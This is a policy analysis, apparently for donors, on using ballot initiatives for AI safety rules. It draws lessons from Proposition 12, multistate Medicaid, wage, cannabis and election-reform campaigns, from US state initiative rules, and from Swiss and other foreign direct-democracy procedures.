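Producers who lost at the ballot and in court turned to Congress, which can override state laws on interstate trade. They usually work through the farm bill, the large package of agriculture and food aid programs that Congress renews every few years. Representative Steve King of Iowa got language against state farm standards into the House versions in 2013 and 2018, but the final laws left it out both times. Members of both parties had opposed the idea, according to *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is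 excluded* (2026) by Humane World for Animals, formerly the Humane Society.

Representative Ashley Hinson, also of Iowa, introduced the latest attempt, the Save Our Bacon Act, in 2025. It would stop states from imposing their confinement standards on meat producers elsewhere, which would remove the most important part of Proposition 12 for pigs and calves. The campaign page *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill* (2026) reports nearly identical language in the farm bill that the House passed in 2026.

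In June, the Senate's agriculture committee left the provision out of its draft farm bill, Bridges (2026) reported in *Senate Ag Committee Farm Bill Spares Animal Welfare Law, for Now*. In August, after the bill failed to pass, the National Pork Producers Council renewed its call for action against Proposition 12, according to Southeast AgNET's *NPPC Expresses Disappointment in Farm Bill Failing to Pass* (2026).

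But the industry was not united. *The Save Our Bacon Act Won't Save American Farms* (Pesek, 2026) describes independent farmers across the country who opposed the override. Some farmers had already paid for new housing and could sell into California at a premium, which they would lose if everyone else could sell there too.

The provision also divided Republicans. The Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ)'s *House Republicans Say Save Our Bacon Push Could Tank Farm Bill Talks* (2026) reports that in early December a group of House Republicans warned their leaders that it could keep the whole farm bill from passing. SEJ's *Congress Forges Compromise To Get Farm Bill Near Finish Line* (2026) reports that on December 6 the leaders of both agriculture committees released a negotiated bill without the provision. Congress had not yet passed that bill, and the pork industry can try again in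 the next one. Funders of a measure like Proposition 12 should expect to spend money in Washington for years afterward.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The ban on sales is the approach that applies best to AI. A California law could cover any AI model that a company offers to Californians, wherever the company trained it, and few developers would want to give up that market. Donors could then change a national industry by winning in one state, as the Humane Society did.

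It is much less clear that AI safety campaigners could win in the same way. Animal campaigners could show voters the harm. Josh Balk of the Humane Society described cages the size of a microwave oven holding six to eight hens. In Washington, Pro-Animal Future's mascot was a four-year-old duck named Olivia. Natalie Fulton, one of the group's organizers, credited Olivia with helping people connect the food to the animal. A campaign on chatbots and children can also point to real victims, such as Adam Raine. A campaign about catastrophic risk has to ask voters to prevent something that has not happened and that experts describe in different ways. The animal welfare record is therefore encouraging for a child safety measure, but is weaker evidence for one on frontier AI.

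The opponents of an AI measure would also be different. Egg and pork producers are numerous, their profits are often thin, and in 2018 they spent nothing through committees of their own. The $10 million that OpenAI reportedly set aside for its shelved measure was more than 14 times what the opponents of Proposition 12 raised. The egg industry spent heavily in 2008 and still lost, but no farm animal campaign has faced spending close to that of the gig companies on Proposition 22. A handful of AI companies would also coordinate more easily than thousands of farmers, although a developer that already met the proposed standard might break with the others, as some pig farmers did.

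Most of the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so many of the producers who had to change under Proposition 12 could not vote on it. The leading AI companies, however, are in California, and their employees, investors and suppliers vote there. Opponents of an AI safety measure could warn about lost jobs and tax revenue, much as opponents did in Denver and Sonoma County. Such local ties don't always defeat a measure, since the egg industry had farms in California in 2008 and still lost. But they are a reason to study a measure's effects on local jobs before filing it.

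The greatest difference is that AI changes faster than animal farming. A pig needs about as much room today as in 2018, so Proposition 12 could set a figure in square feet, give farmers several years to comply and allow amendments only by a four-fifths vote of each house. An AI measure with equally exact thresholds could be out of date before it took effect. Vague wording would last longer, but it would lead to the kind of disputes that weakened Proposition 2. Animal campaigners needed ten years and a second campaign to correct that mistake, which is longer than donors worried about frontier AI expect to have.

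## What donor-funded multistate programs achieved

Propositions 2 and 12 were ten years apart in a single state. Some funders have moved faster by taking similar measures to several states, where they can correct a mistake at the next election. Their results vary widely. The table counts citizen initiatives on statewide ballots, plus Oregon's 2024 ranked-choice measure, which the legislature referred to voters. It excludes wage measures that applied only to tipped workers.

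| Program | Won | Lost | Yes vote | Laws that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid expansion, 2017–2022 | 7 | 1 | 45–61% | All seven, some after delays |
| Higher state minimum wage, 2014–2024 | 14 | 1 | 49–69% | All 14, though legislatures trimmed some |
| Recreational cannabis, 2012–2024 | 14 | 11 | 36–60% | 13, because a court struck down South Dakota's |
| Open primaries and ranked-choice voting, 2024 | 0 | 8 | 30–49% | None |

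### Medicaid expansion

Medicaid is public health insurance for people with low incomes. Under the Affordable Care Act, states can extend it to adults earning up to 138 percent of the federal poverty level, and the federal government pays most of the cost of doing so. Many Republican-led states refused to expand it.

The Fairness Project, a Washington group that funds ballot campaigns, began in October 2015 with the aim of raising state minimum wages and first worked on Medicaid in a 2017 campaign in Maine, according to Ballotpedia's *Fairness Project*. A union of California health care workers started the group with $5 million and was still its main funder in 2018, according to a news summary from the Commonwealth Fund, a health policy foundation. By then the group had spent close to $5 million on campaigns in five states in about a year. Hospitals, which lose money when uninsured patients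 cannot pay, helped fund several of the campaigns, as did the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a nonprofit that pools money from liberal donors.

Georgetown CCF (2020), a health policy center at Georgetown University, lists yes votes of 59 percent in Maine, 61 in Idaho, 54 in Utah, 53 in both Nebraska and Missouri, and 50.5 in Oklahoma. South Dakota followed in 2022 with 56 percent. Though these majorities were modest, the three wins of 2018 alone were expected to bring coverage to about 300,000 people, according to state agency and advocacy group estimates reported by WYSU (2018), a public radio station. The Fairness Project's spending in all five states came to about $17 for each of those people, though other donors paid part of the cost.

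The group considered only states that had refused expansion and allowed initiatives, then narrowed the list with the help of polls and local partners. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reports that the campaigns in Idaho, Nebraska and Utah worked to keep voters from seeing expansion as a Democratic cause. The Fairness Project's polls shortly before the election showed solid support among Republicans, including a 13-point lead among Republican women in Nebraska. Voters in all three states kept Republicans in power in that election.

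The one loss was in Montana, where a measure to renew an expiring expansion got 45 percent of the vote by Georgetown CCF's count. It would have paid for the coverage with a large tobacco tax, and tobacco companies spent about $17 million against it. Utah's measure passed even though it included a small sales tax increase. Montana's tax probably hurt the measure mainly because it fell on a few rich companies. Idaho's campaigners avoided that problem by not naming a funding source, but the legislature then had to find the state's 10 percent share, which gave critics an opening to propose restrictions, as the Commonwealth Fund describes.

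### Minimum wages

Minimum wage measures have the best record of the four programs. Unions and the Fairness Project put them on the ballot in states, many of them Republican, where the legislature would not raise the wage. Arkansas passed one with 68 percent of the vote in 2018, and Florida passed another with 61 percent in the same 2020 election in which it voted for Donald Trump.

The minimum wage question is unusually easy to understand. Bloomberg Government's *Voters Sign Off on Legal Cannabis, Wage Hikes, Wealth Tax* reports that Nebraska's 2022 measure raised the wage from $9 to $15 an hour by 2026. A worker could calculate the benefit without reading the text. Campaigners later used the popularity of wage increases to pass paid sick leave as well. Missouri's Proposition A in 2024 combined a $15 wage with an hour of paid sick leave for every 30 hours worked, according to KFF Health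 News' *Florida, North And South Dakota Reject Pot Legalization*. It won 58 percent of the vote.

The only loss was in California, where voters narrowly rejected an $18 minimum wage in 2024. The state's minimum was already $16, and fast-food workers and some cities had higher ones, so fewer voters stood to gain than in Nebraska. The loss matters to AI safety donors because a state that votes heavily for Democrats turned down a measure that had passed almost everywhere else.

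### Cannabis

Cannabis campaigners had more difficulty and took much longer. In the 1990s three rich businessmen, George Soros, Peter Lewis and John Sperling, paid for much of the early work. California approved medical cannabis in 1996 with 56 percent of the vote. Washington State voters rejected a broader measure in 1997 that also covered drugs such as heroin and LSD, then approved one limited to cannabis in 1998. By 2000 Alaska, Oregon, Nevada, Maine and Colorado had approved medical cannabis measures too.

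These early wins largely determined where campaigners went next. Of the 12 states where voters approved an initiative for recreational cannabis between 2012 and 2020, all but South Dakota had already approved medical cannabis at the ballot. South Dakota approved both on the same day. Many advocates also preferred presidential election years, when more young people vote. *Pot, Guns, and the Minimum Wage* (Jessen, Bolar and Quinn, 2016) counts nine states with medical or recreational cannabis measures on the ballot in November 2016. Only Arizona's measure failed.

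The program then ran out of states where it could win easily. Voters approved 12 of 16 recreational cannabis initiatives from 2012 to 2020, but only two of nine from 2022 to 2024. The most expensive defeat was in Florida in 2024, where supporters raised roughly $150 million, most of it from the cannabis company Trulieve. More than half of voters supported the amendment, but it needed 60 percent to pass (Roll Call, 2024). Voters in North Dakota and South Dakota rejected legalization on the same day.

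Repeated ballot campaigns for recreational cannabis have had mixed results. Advocates often argue that a defeat is a step toward winning, and Durning (2024), in *Election Reform Measures Lost; Election Reform Didn’t*, cites Alaska, where support rose from 41 percent in 2000 to 44 in 2004 and 53 in 2014. But in North Dakota the yes vote rose over three attempts without reaching a majority, and in South Dakota it fell from 54 percent in 2020 to 44 percent in 2024. National opinion on cannabis shifted a great deal between Alaska's votes, and a funder who tries again without such a shift may lose again.

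Cannabis legalization campaigners were on the defensive in November 2026. *2026 US Elections* (Berriex, 2026) lists Idaho and Massachusetts as the states with cannabis measures, and both measures were restrictive. In Massachusetts, a proposal to repeal key parts of legalization was losing by about three to one with over 80 percent of the vote counted, according to NORML's *Massachusetts Overwhelmingly Rejects Marijuana Legalization Repeal Measure* (2026). Idaho voters rejected an amendment that would have limited their power to legalize the drug, Angell (2026) reports in *Idaho Voters Reject Ballot Measure That Would Have Restricted Their Own Ability*. Voters tend to vote no when in doubt, which also makes existing laws hard to repeal.

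### The election reform defeats of 2024

Voters across the US rejected election reforms in 2024, even though supporters raised about $110 million for statewide measures, far more than their opponents, according to the Associated Press analysis in ABC News' *Voters rejected historic election reforms across the US*. The reformers wanted open primaries, in which candidates of all parties compete on one ballot, and ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Unite America, a Denver organization that funds election reform, spent around $70 million.

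Voters in seven states rejected all eight of the reformers' proposals. Alaska voters kept their system, which combines both reforms, by fewer than a thousand votes, and Washington, DC, adopted ranked-choice voting with 73 percent of the vote. The table gives Durning's figures for four northwestern states.

| State | Vote for reform | Supporters spent | Opponents spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska (to keep its system) | 50.1% | Over $13 million | About $100,000 |
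| Montana (two measures) | 49% and 40% | About $22 million | About $3 million |
| Oregon | 42% | $9 million | Under $15,000 |
| Idaho | 30% | Over $5 million | Under $500,000 |

The Alaska campaign cost more than $80 per vote, against $1.76 for Proposition 12.

Five days before the election, Unite America's executive director, Nick Troiano, predicted in a memo, *No Matter What Happens* (Troiano, 2024), that most of the reform initiatives would probably fail, and accepted that all the main ones might. He explained that the group had ranked 12 campaigns by "policy impact and political viability". Its strategy was to make many attempts, on the theory that a young movement needs them to make progress. That is a reasonable way to spend money if each attempt is cheap or teaches something new, but these campaigns were expensive and several failed for similar reasons.

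One reason was that support was shallow. According to Troiano, over 75 percent of Democrats, Republicans and independents agreed with the principles behind the reforms, but this support was "wide but not deep," and a trusted source could easily turn people against a measure. In most of these states, the vote for reform was at least 25 points lower than the level of agreement Troiano reported. A poll showing that three-quarters of Californians want AI companies to act safely would be no better evidence that they would vote for a particular AI measure.

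The sources voters trusted were often the political parties. According to OPB's *Ballot measures to upend state election systems failed across the country* (2024), the two main parties were the chief opponents. They argued that open primaries would weaken their control over their own elections and that ranked-choice voting would confuse people. In Oregon, opponents needed hardly any advertising. Matsusaka's review of the research explains why opposition could succeed with so little spending. Most people rely on endorsements from groups they know instead of studying the text of a measure.

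The reformers also combined proposals that had different levels of support. In Montana, which put two measures on the ballot separately, open primaries got nine points more than a requirement that winners have a majority. Brookings takes this as a sign that reformers should package their ideas differently. The comparison is imperfect because the majority measure let the legislature decide how to produce a majority, and some people may have voted against that uncertainty. Still, polling on each part could have shown the gap before donors paid for both. An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that bundling also turned likely allies into opponents, with progressive groups in Colorado and Nevada campaigning against the combined measures.

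John Opdycke, who leads the advocacy group Open Primaries, told the Associated Press that some campaigns had started too early and relied on advertising before they had enough local support. Durning makes a similar point about Maine, where Portland used ranked-choice voting for five years before a statewide campaign began. The campaign's most persuasive advertisements were interviews with ordinary Portland residents. A ballot program for AI safety would struggle to copy this, because residents of a city with a rule on frontier AI would have little to observe.

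The November 2026 results fit the pattern. Alaskans again rejected a repeal, with 52.6 percent voting against it in the count reported in Griffiths's *Alaska Open Primaries, Ranked Choice Voting Win by Widest Margin Yet* (2026). Massachusetts voters appeared to reject all-party primaries, according to State House News Service's *Massachusetts Rejects All-Party Primaries, Legal Marijuana Rollback* (2026). Ranked-choice voting still does much better in cities, where it has won 36 of the last 38 measures, according to Oberstaedt and Buskey's *Alaska approves ranked choice voting for third time in a row* (2026). But city councils often put these measures on the ballot themselves, so many start with local politicians' support.

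### What separated the winners from the losers

The winning programs mostly offered voters a specific benefit. Under the Medicaid measures, people without insurance could get it, and the wage measures would raise a worker's pay from $9 an hour to $15. Cannabis measures offered something nearly as concrete, at least to people who used the drug. Election reformers promised better government, which voters would have to take on trust. A measure on catastrophic AI risk would also offer a benefit that voters had to take on trust, while one that let parents sue over harm to a child would be closer to the wage and Medicaid measures.

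Weak opposition helped, but budgets are a poor measure of how strong the opposition is. Montana's Medicaid measure lost to a rich industry, while Oregon's voting measure lost even though its opponents spent almost nothing. Donors need to know who will publicly oppose a measure and whether voters trust them, as well as how much they can spend. The Medicaid campaigns handled opposition well by partnering with local health care groups and keeping enough Republican voters on their side to win in states where most politicians opposed them.

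Campaigns still need that work in a favorable election year. In November 2026 Democrats did well, but "a host of liberal ballot initiatives failed", wrote David Weigel of Semafor in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Broke with Democrats On Ballot Initiatives* (2026). The reverse happened in 2018, when Medicaid expansion won in states that elected Republicans. Many voters evidently judge a policy separately from the party that favors it.

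The main advantage of working in several states is that campaigns can reuse a measure's text. Federal rules already defined who would gain Medicaid coverage, so campaigners in each state could propose the same income limit and cite results from states that had already expanded the program. A minimum wage measure needs little more than an amount and a timetable. No comparable template exists for frontier AI, so the first campaign would have to pay for drafting and research that only later campaigns could reuse.

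### How selection distorts the record

The Fairness Project appears to have won an unusually large share of its campaigns. It reported winning 23 of 24 before the 2022 elections in its *People-Powered Ballot Measures Help Fulfill the ACA’s Promise*, and nine of 11 in 2023 and 2024 in its *Ballot Measures Ushered in Massive Wins for Abortion Rights and Working Families*. Ballotpedia's *2024 ballot measure election results* reports that voters approved 64 percent of all 146 statewide measures in November 2024, including many uncontroversial measures that legislatures had referred to the ballot.

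Much of the gap in win rates probably comes from choosing measures carefully. A funder who polls first and drops the weak measures will win most of the rest, and nobody counts the dropped ones as losses. For example, campaigners in Florida have postponed a Medicaid measure more than once, and the totals don't include it. If one funder polls ten states and files in the best two, while another files the same text in all ten, the first will have a much better win rate even if the second changes more laws.

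Funders usually start in states where they expect to win, so early results overstate how well a program will do later. For example, three-quarters of cannabis measures passed up to 2020, but fewer than a quarter have passed since.

Medicaid measures won seven of eight votes, which is a fair estimate of the odds for a popular, well-tested measure in a state that the funder chose carefully, but not for an AI measure that nobody has polled. Donors can get a better estimate by asking experienced funders how many measures they tested and dropped for each one they filed, and how much early support was enough to win.

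## Choosing a US state for a first AI measure

The Medicaid campaigns won so often partly because their funder chose its states carefully. AI safety donors have to choose without any results from earlier AI measures, and some important states are unavailable. Texas and New York have no statewide initiative, while Florida and Illinois allow only constitutional amendments. The State Democracy Research Initiative's *Direct Democracy in the States* surveys the procedures of all 50 states.

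### How the rules differ

The table compares nine states that allow initiated statutes. The signature counts come from Ballotpedia's *Ballot measure petition deadlines and requirements, 2026*.

| State | Route for a statute | Signatures for a statute | Signatures for an amendment | Geographic rule for a statute | Legislature's power to change a voter-approved statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Direct | 255,949 | 383,923 | None | Three-fourths of each house, and only to further its purpose |
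| California | Direct | 546,651 | 874,641 | None | None, unless the measure allows it |
| Colorado | Direct | 124,238 | 124,238 | None | Simple majority |
| Massachusetts | Indirect | 74,574, then 12,429 | 74,574 | At most a quarter from one county | Simple majority |
| Michigan | Indirect | 356,958 | 446,198 | None | Three-fourths of each house, unless the measure says otherwise |
| Nevada | Indirect | 102,362 | 148,788 | A quarter from each of four districts | None for three years, then simple majority |
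| Ohio | Indirect | 124,046, then 124,046 | 413,487 | Minimum in 44 of 88 counties | Simple majority |
| Oregon | Direct | 117,173 | 156,231 | None | Simple majority |
| Washington | Direct or indirect | 308,911 | Not allowed | None | Two-thirds for two years, then simple majority |

Most of these requirements will change for 2028 because they depend on turnout in November 2026. Based on the votes cast for governor, a Michigan statute will need about 383,000 signatures, 7 percent more than before. Nissen (2026) warned of the increase in *Why it will be harder to get citizen initiatives*. Ohio's requirement will rise by 13 percent, to about 140,000 signatures in each of its two rounds, while Arizona's will barely change. California's new figure is not yet official because the state has until December 11 to certify its results, according to CalMatters' *Live California election results* (2026).

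Washington's signature requirement for initiatives fell by 4.81 percent after the 2024 election, according to Ballotpedia's *Nine states have new initiative signature requirements* (2025). The state elects its governor in presidential years, so the requirement will stay the same through the 2028 ballot.

Rules that require signatures from different parts of a state make a petition more expensive than the total number of signatures suggests, because collectors have to work outside the big cities. Ballotpedia's *Signature distribution requirements for ballot initiatives* counts 17 of 26 initiative states with such a rule. Ohio also requires 1,000 signatures before the attorney general will review a proposal, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *Initiative and Referendum Signature Requirements*. Legislatures sometimes tighten these rules, but *Voters Are Siding with Direct Democracy in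 Seven States* (Sabino, 2026) reports that voters in several states rejected new limits in November 2026.

A statute generally passes with a simple majority in all nine states. In Massachusetts, the yes votes must also equal at least 30 percent of all ballots cast. Since 2022, Arizona has required 60 percent for measures that create a tax, so a measure that taxed AI companies to pay for a regulator would be much harder to pass there. Colorado requires 55 percent for most constitutional amendments, along with signatures from every state senate district.

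The single-subject rule is riskier in some states than in others. California's courts apply it loosely. Massachusetts requires the parts of a measure to be related, and in 2022 its highest court blocked a measure backed by Uber and Lyft that combined drivers' employment status with limits on the companies' liability to third parties. Colorado officials check for a single subject before anyone collects signatures, so a rejection costs the campaign little. In Washington the ruling can come after the vote, as it did in 2020, when the state's Supreme Court struck down a cut in car registration fees that voters had approved in 2019.

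Advertising costs depend on how many media markets a campaign has to cover. A California campaign has to advertise in Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and Sacramento, while Denver's stations reach most of Colorado. Boston's stations also reach New Hampshire, so a Massachusetts campaign pays for some viewers who cannot vote on its measure. In 2028, presidential campaigns will probably drive up ad prices in Arizona, Michigan and Nevada.

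Polls on AI are a weaker reason to prefer one state over another. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*, reports strong support in two states that often vote Republican. But Iowa has no statewide initiative process, and election reformers polled similarly well before they lost in 2024. Donors need polls that test the same draft text in each candidate state and include the arguments opponents would make.

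### Arizona's Voter Protection Act

Arizona voters approved medical use of cannabis and other drugs in 1996, and the legislature blocked much of the measure the next year. Voters responded in 1998 with Proposition 105, the Voter Protection Act, which passed by 52 percent to 48. The legislature can no longer repeal a voter-approved law. The Arizona Daily Star reports that lawmakers need a three-fourths vote to amend one or to divert money that voters set aside for a project. Any amendment must also further the law's purpose.

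In 2022, Arizona legislators asked voters to let them amend or repeal a ballot measure if the state or US Supreme Court had found part of it invalid. Voters rejected the proposal, 63.6 percent to 36.4 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *Arizona Legislative Changes to Ballot Initiatives with Invalid Provisions Amendment (2022)*.

This would protect an AI law from industry lobbying but also make it hard to correct. An amendment needs three-fourths of the Arizona House, or 45 of 60 votes. Democrats won 37 seats in November 2026, so even a better definition of a frontier model would need support from both parties. Because the requirement is in Arizona's constitution, proponents can't choose an easier rule for amendments, as they can in California, but they can let a state agency update technical details.

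Arizona has also become stricter about what a measure may contain. Its Supreme Court exempted initiatives from the single-subject rule in 2017, according to Bloomberg Government's *Impeding Citizen-Driven Initiatives Is Latest Election Law Fight*, but voters extended the rule to them in 2022. A court ruling can also keep a measure off the ballot. The Protect Education Act, which would have changed the state's school voucher program, missed the 2026 ballot after a state Supreme Court ruling (Thorington 2026, *Protect Education Act fails to qualify for November ballot*).

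### The Massachusetts and Nevada procedures

Ten voters start a Massachusetts initiative by submitting its text to the attorney general by early August of the year before the vote. The attorney general decides whether the constitution allows the measure. For the 2028 ballot, the first round of signatures would be due on November 17, 2027. The legislature then has until early May 2028 to pass the proposal, and it may also put its own alternative on the ballot. If it does not pass the proposal, the proponents need a smaller second round of signatures by June 21.

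Between the two rounds in Massachusetts, the proponents may make small improvements to the text if the attorney general agrees that the changes do not alter its substance. This is especially useful for an AI measure. The proponents could still fix a drafting error found in May 2028, more than seven months after a California text would have become final.

Nevada's most unusual rule applies only to constitutional amendments, which must win two general elections in a row. Nevadans approved an amendment for open primaries and ranked-choice voting in 2022 but rejected it in 2024, so its funders paid for two campaigns without changing the law. *Democracy is on the ballot* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that a voter ID amendment did pass twice, the second time in November 2026. Reaching the first vote is also difficult. Lawsuits and trouble collecting signatures kept six new amendments off the 2026 ballot,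 according to *There will be no new statewide ballot questions this year* (News From The States, 2026).

Nevada voters need to approve a statute only once, but its signatures are due about two years before the election so that the legislature can consider it first. The deadline for the 2026 ballot was November 20, 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Citizen-initiated ballot measures have different signature deadlines in each state*. By the same rule, the deadline for 2028 passed on November 18, 2026. Nevada voters therefore cannot give final approval to a new AI measure of either kind before 2030, which rules the state out for most donors.

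### What a state can require of an AI developer

A state has the most power over a company headquartered there. It can regulate what the company does inside the state even if no resident uses its models. For example, it could require the company to protect its models from theft, test them before using them internally and let employees report dangers without losing their jobs. The state's courts can also hear almost any lawsuit against the company.

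Alexander Oldham's proposed AI commission would have used this kind of power. Companies would have had to notify it before expanding the capabilities of their AI systems, according to Ballotpedia, so the rule would have applied well before a company had anything to sell.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered in California, and Microsoft and Amazon are headquartered in Washington. The other seven states in the table have no leading frontier developer. Many companies are incorporated in Delaware, which gives that state power over their internal governance, but Delaware has no ballot initiative process. A state with a large data center can regulate the site, including its security, but the company could do its next training run elsewhere.

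A state can set conditions for selling there, even if the developer has no other presence in the state. Those conditions can cover work done elsewhere, as Proposition 12's did for pork. Arizona could bar companies from offering a frontier model to Arizonans without an independent safety audit, even if the audit took place in San Francisco. Arizonans harmed by the model could usually sue in Arizona courts, because the company had chosen to do business there.

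This power does not cover a model that a company in another state uses only internally, and a company can avoid the rule by leaving the state's market. About 10.9 million Californians voted for governor in 2022, more than four times as many people as in Arizona, so leaving California's market would cost a company much more.

A state can do very little about a developer that isn't based there and doesn't offer its models there. It can't tell a company in another state how to train a model. Residents harmed by the model might have a claim under state law, but the state's courts could hear it only if the company had enough connection to the state. A foreign developer that posts a free model online for anyone to download might not have enough. The state could still stop its own agencies from buying an outside developer's models and restrict how local businesses use them. Federal law and the Constitution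 may limit all of these powers.

### Two donors who should choose differently

A donor who wants binding rules on how frontier developers train and secure their models should choose California, despite the higher cost. Only California and Washington have leading developers based there, and California has more of them and better protects the law from changes by the legislature. Washington could regulate Microsoft and Amazon fully, but it could regulate OpenAI and Anthropic mainly as sellers, and its legislature could rewrite the law by simple majority after two years. If polling in California is poor, Arizona is a reasonable second choice for rules on products, but not for rules on internal research.

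For a donor who wants a cheap first precedent, such as a law requiring independent audits of any frontier model offered in the state, the cost of the campaign matters more than where AI companies are based. The state needs authority only over the companies that sell there. Colorado, Massachusetts and Oregon all require far fewer signatures than California.

Massachusetts requires the fewest signatures, about 87,000 over two rounds, but the campaign has to organize two drives and keep making its case to the legislature between them. Oregon's low requirement may make qualifying look easier than it is. In late June 2026, only one citizen petition was on track for the state's ballot, fewer than in previous elections (Maldonado 2026, *Nearly every proposed Oregon initiative won’t make it onto the November ballot*). Colorado is probably the best choice for this donor because it needs only one drive,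 has no geographic signature rule for statutes, and requires less than a quarter as many signatures as California.

Colorado's legislature could weaken the law with an ordinary bill. That matters less if the donor mainly wants to show that voters will pass such a law and to produce a text that other states can reuse. The larger risk is that AI companies see Colorado as a test case and spend as heavily there as they would in a bigger state. The campaign would then no longer be cheap, and a defeat could discourage legislators elsewhere.

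Ohio is less attractive for either donor, despite its encouraging poll. It requires two large rounds of signatures, and its legislature has changed laws that voters passed. *Constitutional Limits on Legislative Overrides of Statutory Initiatives in Ohio* (2025) argues in the Northwestern law review that the state constitution restricts such changes, using the 2006 smoking ban and the 2023 cannabis law as examples. A donor should not rely on courts to accept that argument.

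Washington is worth considering for a donor who wants a result quickly, because it also votes on initiatives in odd-numbered years. Signatures for the November 2027 ballot are due on July 2, 2027. The result would come too late to change the wording of a 2028 California measure, but donors could use it to decide whether to keep paying for signatures there.

### For and against starting in California

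The best argument for California is that it can regulate developers' research as well as their products. Many companies that complied there would also find it simpler to follow the same standard nationwide.

The main argument against California is the cost, both of signatures and of a campaign against AI companies in their home state. California already has SB 53 and Adam's Law, so a new measure might add less there than in a state with no comparable rules. The next governor might also sign a stronger bill, which would make the campaign unnecessary.

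### City and county measures

Local measures need far fewer signatures than statewide ones. In San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, roughly 10,000 signatures can put a proposed ordinance on the ballot. But a city has only the powers its state gives it, and state law can override local rules (preemption). SB 53 bars California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier AI developers manage catastrophic risk, so a San Francisco initiative on that subject would almost certainly fail in court.

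Cities and counties have more freedom over land, public services and their own operations. They can often decide which AI systems their departments may buy or use, and restrict where companies build data centers, as many voters did in November 2026. In 2020 voters in Portland, Maine, banned city officials from using facial recognition. Some cities can also tax large companies. In 2018 San Francisco voters approved a tax on big businesses to pay for homeless services. A similar tax on AI developers, however, would give them a reason to move.

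Local measures can give a donor experience and evidence about which messages work, for much less than the price of a statewide campaign. They are a poor way to make frontier AI safer, because a developer can usually avoid a local rule by moving a short distance.

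## Direct democracy outside the United States

National rules are harder to avoid than city rules. Several countries let citizens force a vote on national policy, and the European Union (EU) lets them formally request a new law. The table compares the procedures a donor might consider.

| Procedure | What citizens can do | What success requires | Legal effect | Money from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
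| Swiss constitutional initiative | Propose an amendment | A majority of voters and of cantons | Binding, though parliament usually writes the detailed law | Banned |
| Swiss optional referendum | Challenge a new federal law | A majority of voters | Binding | Banned |
| European Citizens' Initiative | Ask for an EU law | A million signatures; there is no vote | The European Commission must reply | Allowed, with disclosure |
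| Italian repeal referendum | Strike out all or part of a law | A majority, with turnout above half | Binding | Restricted for parties, less clear for referendum committees |
| Taiwanese referendum | Repeal a law, set the principle of a new one or decide a major policy | A majority that includes a quarter of all eligible voters | Binding, though the legislature writes any new law | Banned |
| German state referendum | Propose a state law | A majority, in most states with a minimum share of the electorate | Binding if the proposal is a complete law | Depends on the state |

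### The Swiss constitutional initiative

Swiss citizens cannot propose an ordinary federal law, so anyone who wants a new national rule has to propose a constitutional amendment. Organizers have 18 months to collect 100,000 signatures. California requires more than five times as many signatures for a statute in a third of the time, though it has about four times as many voters.

An amendment to the Swiss constitution needs a majority of voters nationwide and a majority of the cantons, the country's 26 states. Six cantons have half a vote each, so there are 23 cantonal votes and an initiative must win 12. This gives small rural cantons a great deal of power. In 2020 an initiative to make Swiss companies liable for human rights abuses and environmental damage abroad failed because it won only 8.5 cantonal votes, despite winning 50.7 percent of the popular vote. An initiative to put duties on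 AI companies could fail in the same way if its support came mainly from the cities.

Parliament cannot change the text of an initiative, but it can respond with a counterproposal. A direct counterproposal is a rival amendment on the same ballot. Voters may approve both and mark which one they prefer if both pass. This makes it harder for a company to block a strict measure with a weak one, as OpenAI could have done in California.

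An indirect counterproposal is usually an ordinary law that parliament passes hoping the organizers will withdraw their initiative. Organizers often do, according to Parlamentsdienste's *Faktenblatt Volksinitiative* (2025), a Swiss parliament fact sheet. From December 2007 to March 2025, parliament opposed 58 initiatives without offering an alternative. Voters approved three and rejected 50, and organizers withdrew five. Parliament opposed another 26 but offered an indirect counterproposal. Organizers withdrew 12 of these initiatives, and voters approved five and rejected nine. Parliament probably makes offers mainly when an initiative looks popular, so the offers themselves may not explain the difference. Still, organizers were more likely to get a law from parliament than to win at the polls.

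The process is slow. Parliament has 30 months from the filing of the signatures to decide its position, and it can take another year if one chamber has approved a counterproposal. The vote then follows within ten months, or up to 16 around a federal election.

A successful Swiss initiative may achieve less than its organizers wanted, because most constitutional amendments need a further law to apply them. In 2014 voters approved an initiative for immigration quotas, but parliament passed a much milder law that helped job seekers already in Switzerland. Swiss courts cannot strike down a federal law for violating the constitution, so the organizers could do little except campaign for another vote.

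### Swiss votes on new technology laws

Swiss citizens can also challenge a law that parliament has just passed through the optional referendum, the counterpart of California's popular referendum. They need 50,000 signatures within 100 days. The law then goes to a vote decided by a simple majority of voters, with no requirement for a majority of cantons.

Opponents of electronic identity have used the procedure twice. In 2021 voters rejected a digital ID that private companies would have issued. Parliament then passed a state-run version, which opponents also challenged, collecting 55,344 valid signatures according to the Swiss Confederation's *e-ID* (2025). Voters approved that law in September 2025 with 50.39 percent in favor, according to the Swiss Confederation's *e-ID law approved at the ballot box* (2025). Only 7.5 cantons voted in favor, as Le News' *Swiss voters back digital IDs and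 homeowner tax reform* (2025) reports, so a constitutional amendment with the same result would have failed.

Swissinfo's *Five lessons from Swiss voters’ acceptance of e-ID* explains that the e-ID vote was close partly because a proposed property tax change on the same ballot brought out conservative rural voters, who nearly defeated the ID law. Campaigners cannot choose what else is on the ballot, and a technical proposal with shallow support is especially vulnerable when another question brings out its opponents.

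Nuclear power is the next major technology question. In October 2026 an alliance of left-wing and centrist parties submitted more than 131,800 signatures against a law that would end the ban on new nuclear plants, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). The government had proposed the law as an indirect counterproposal to an initiative on electricity supply. Opponents can therefore force a vote even on a compromise that satisfied an initiative's organizers, and they could do the same with a compromise on AI.

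### The Internet Initiative

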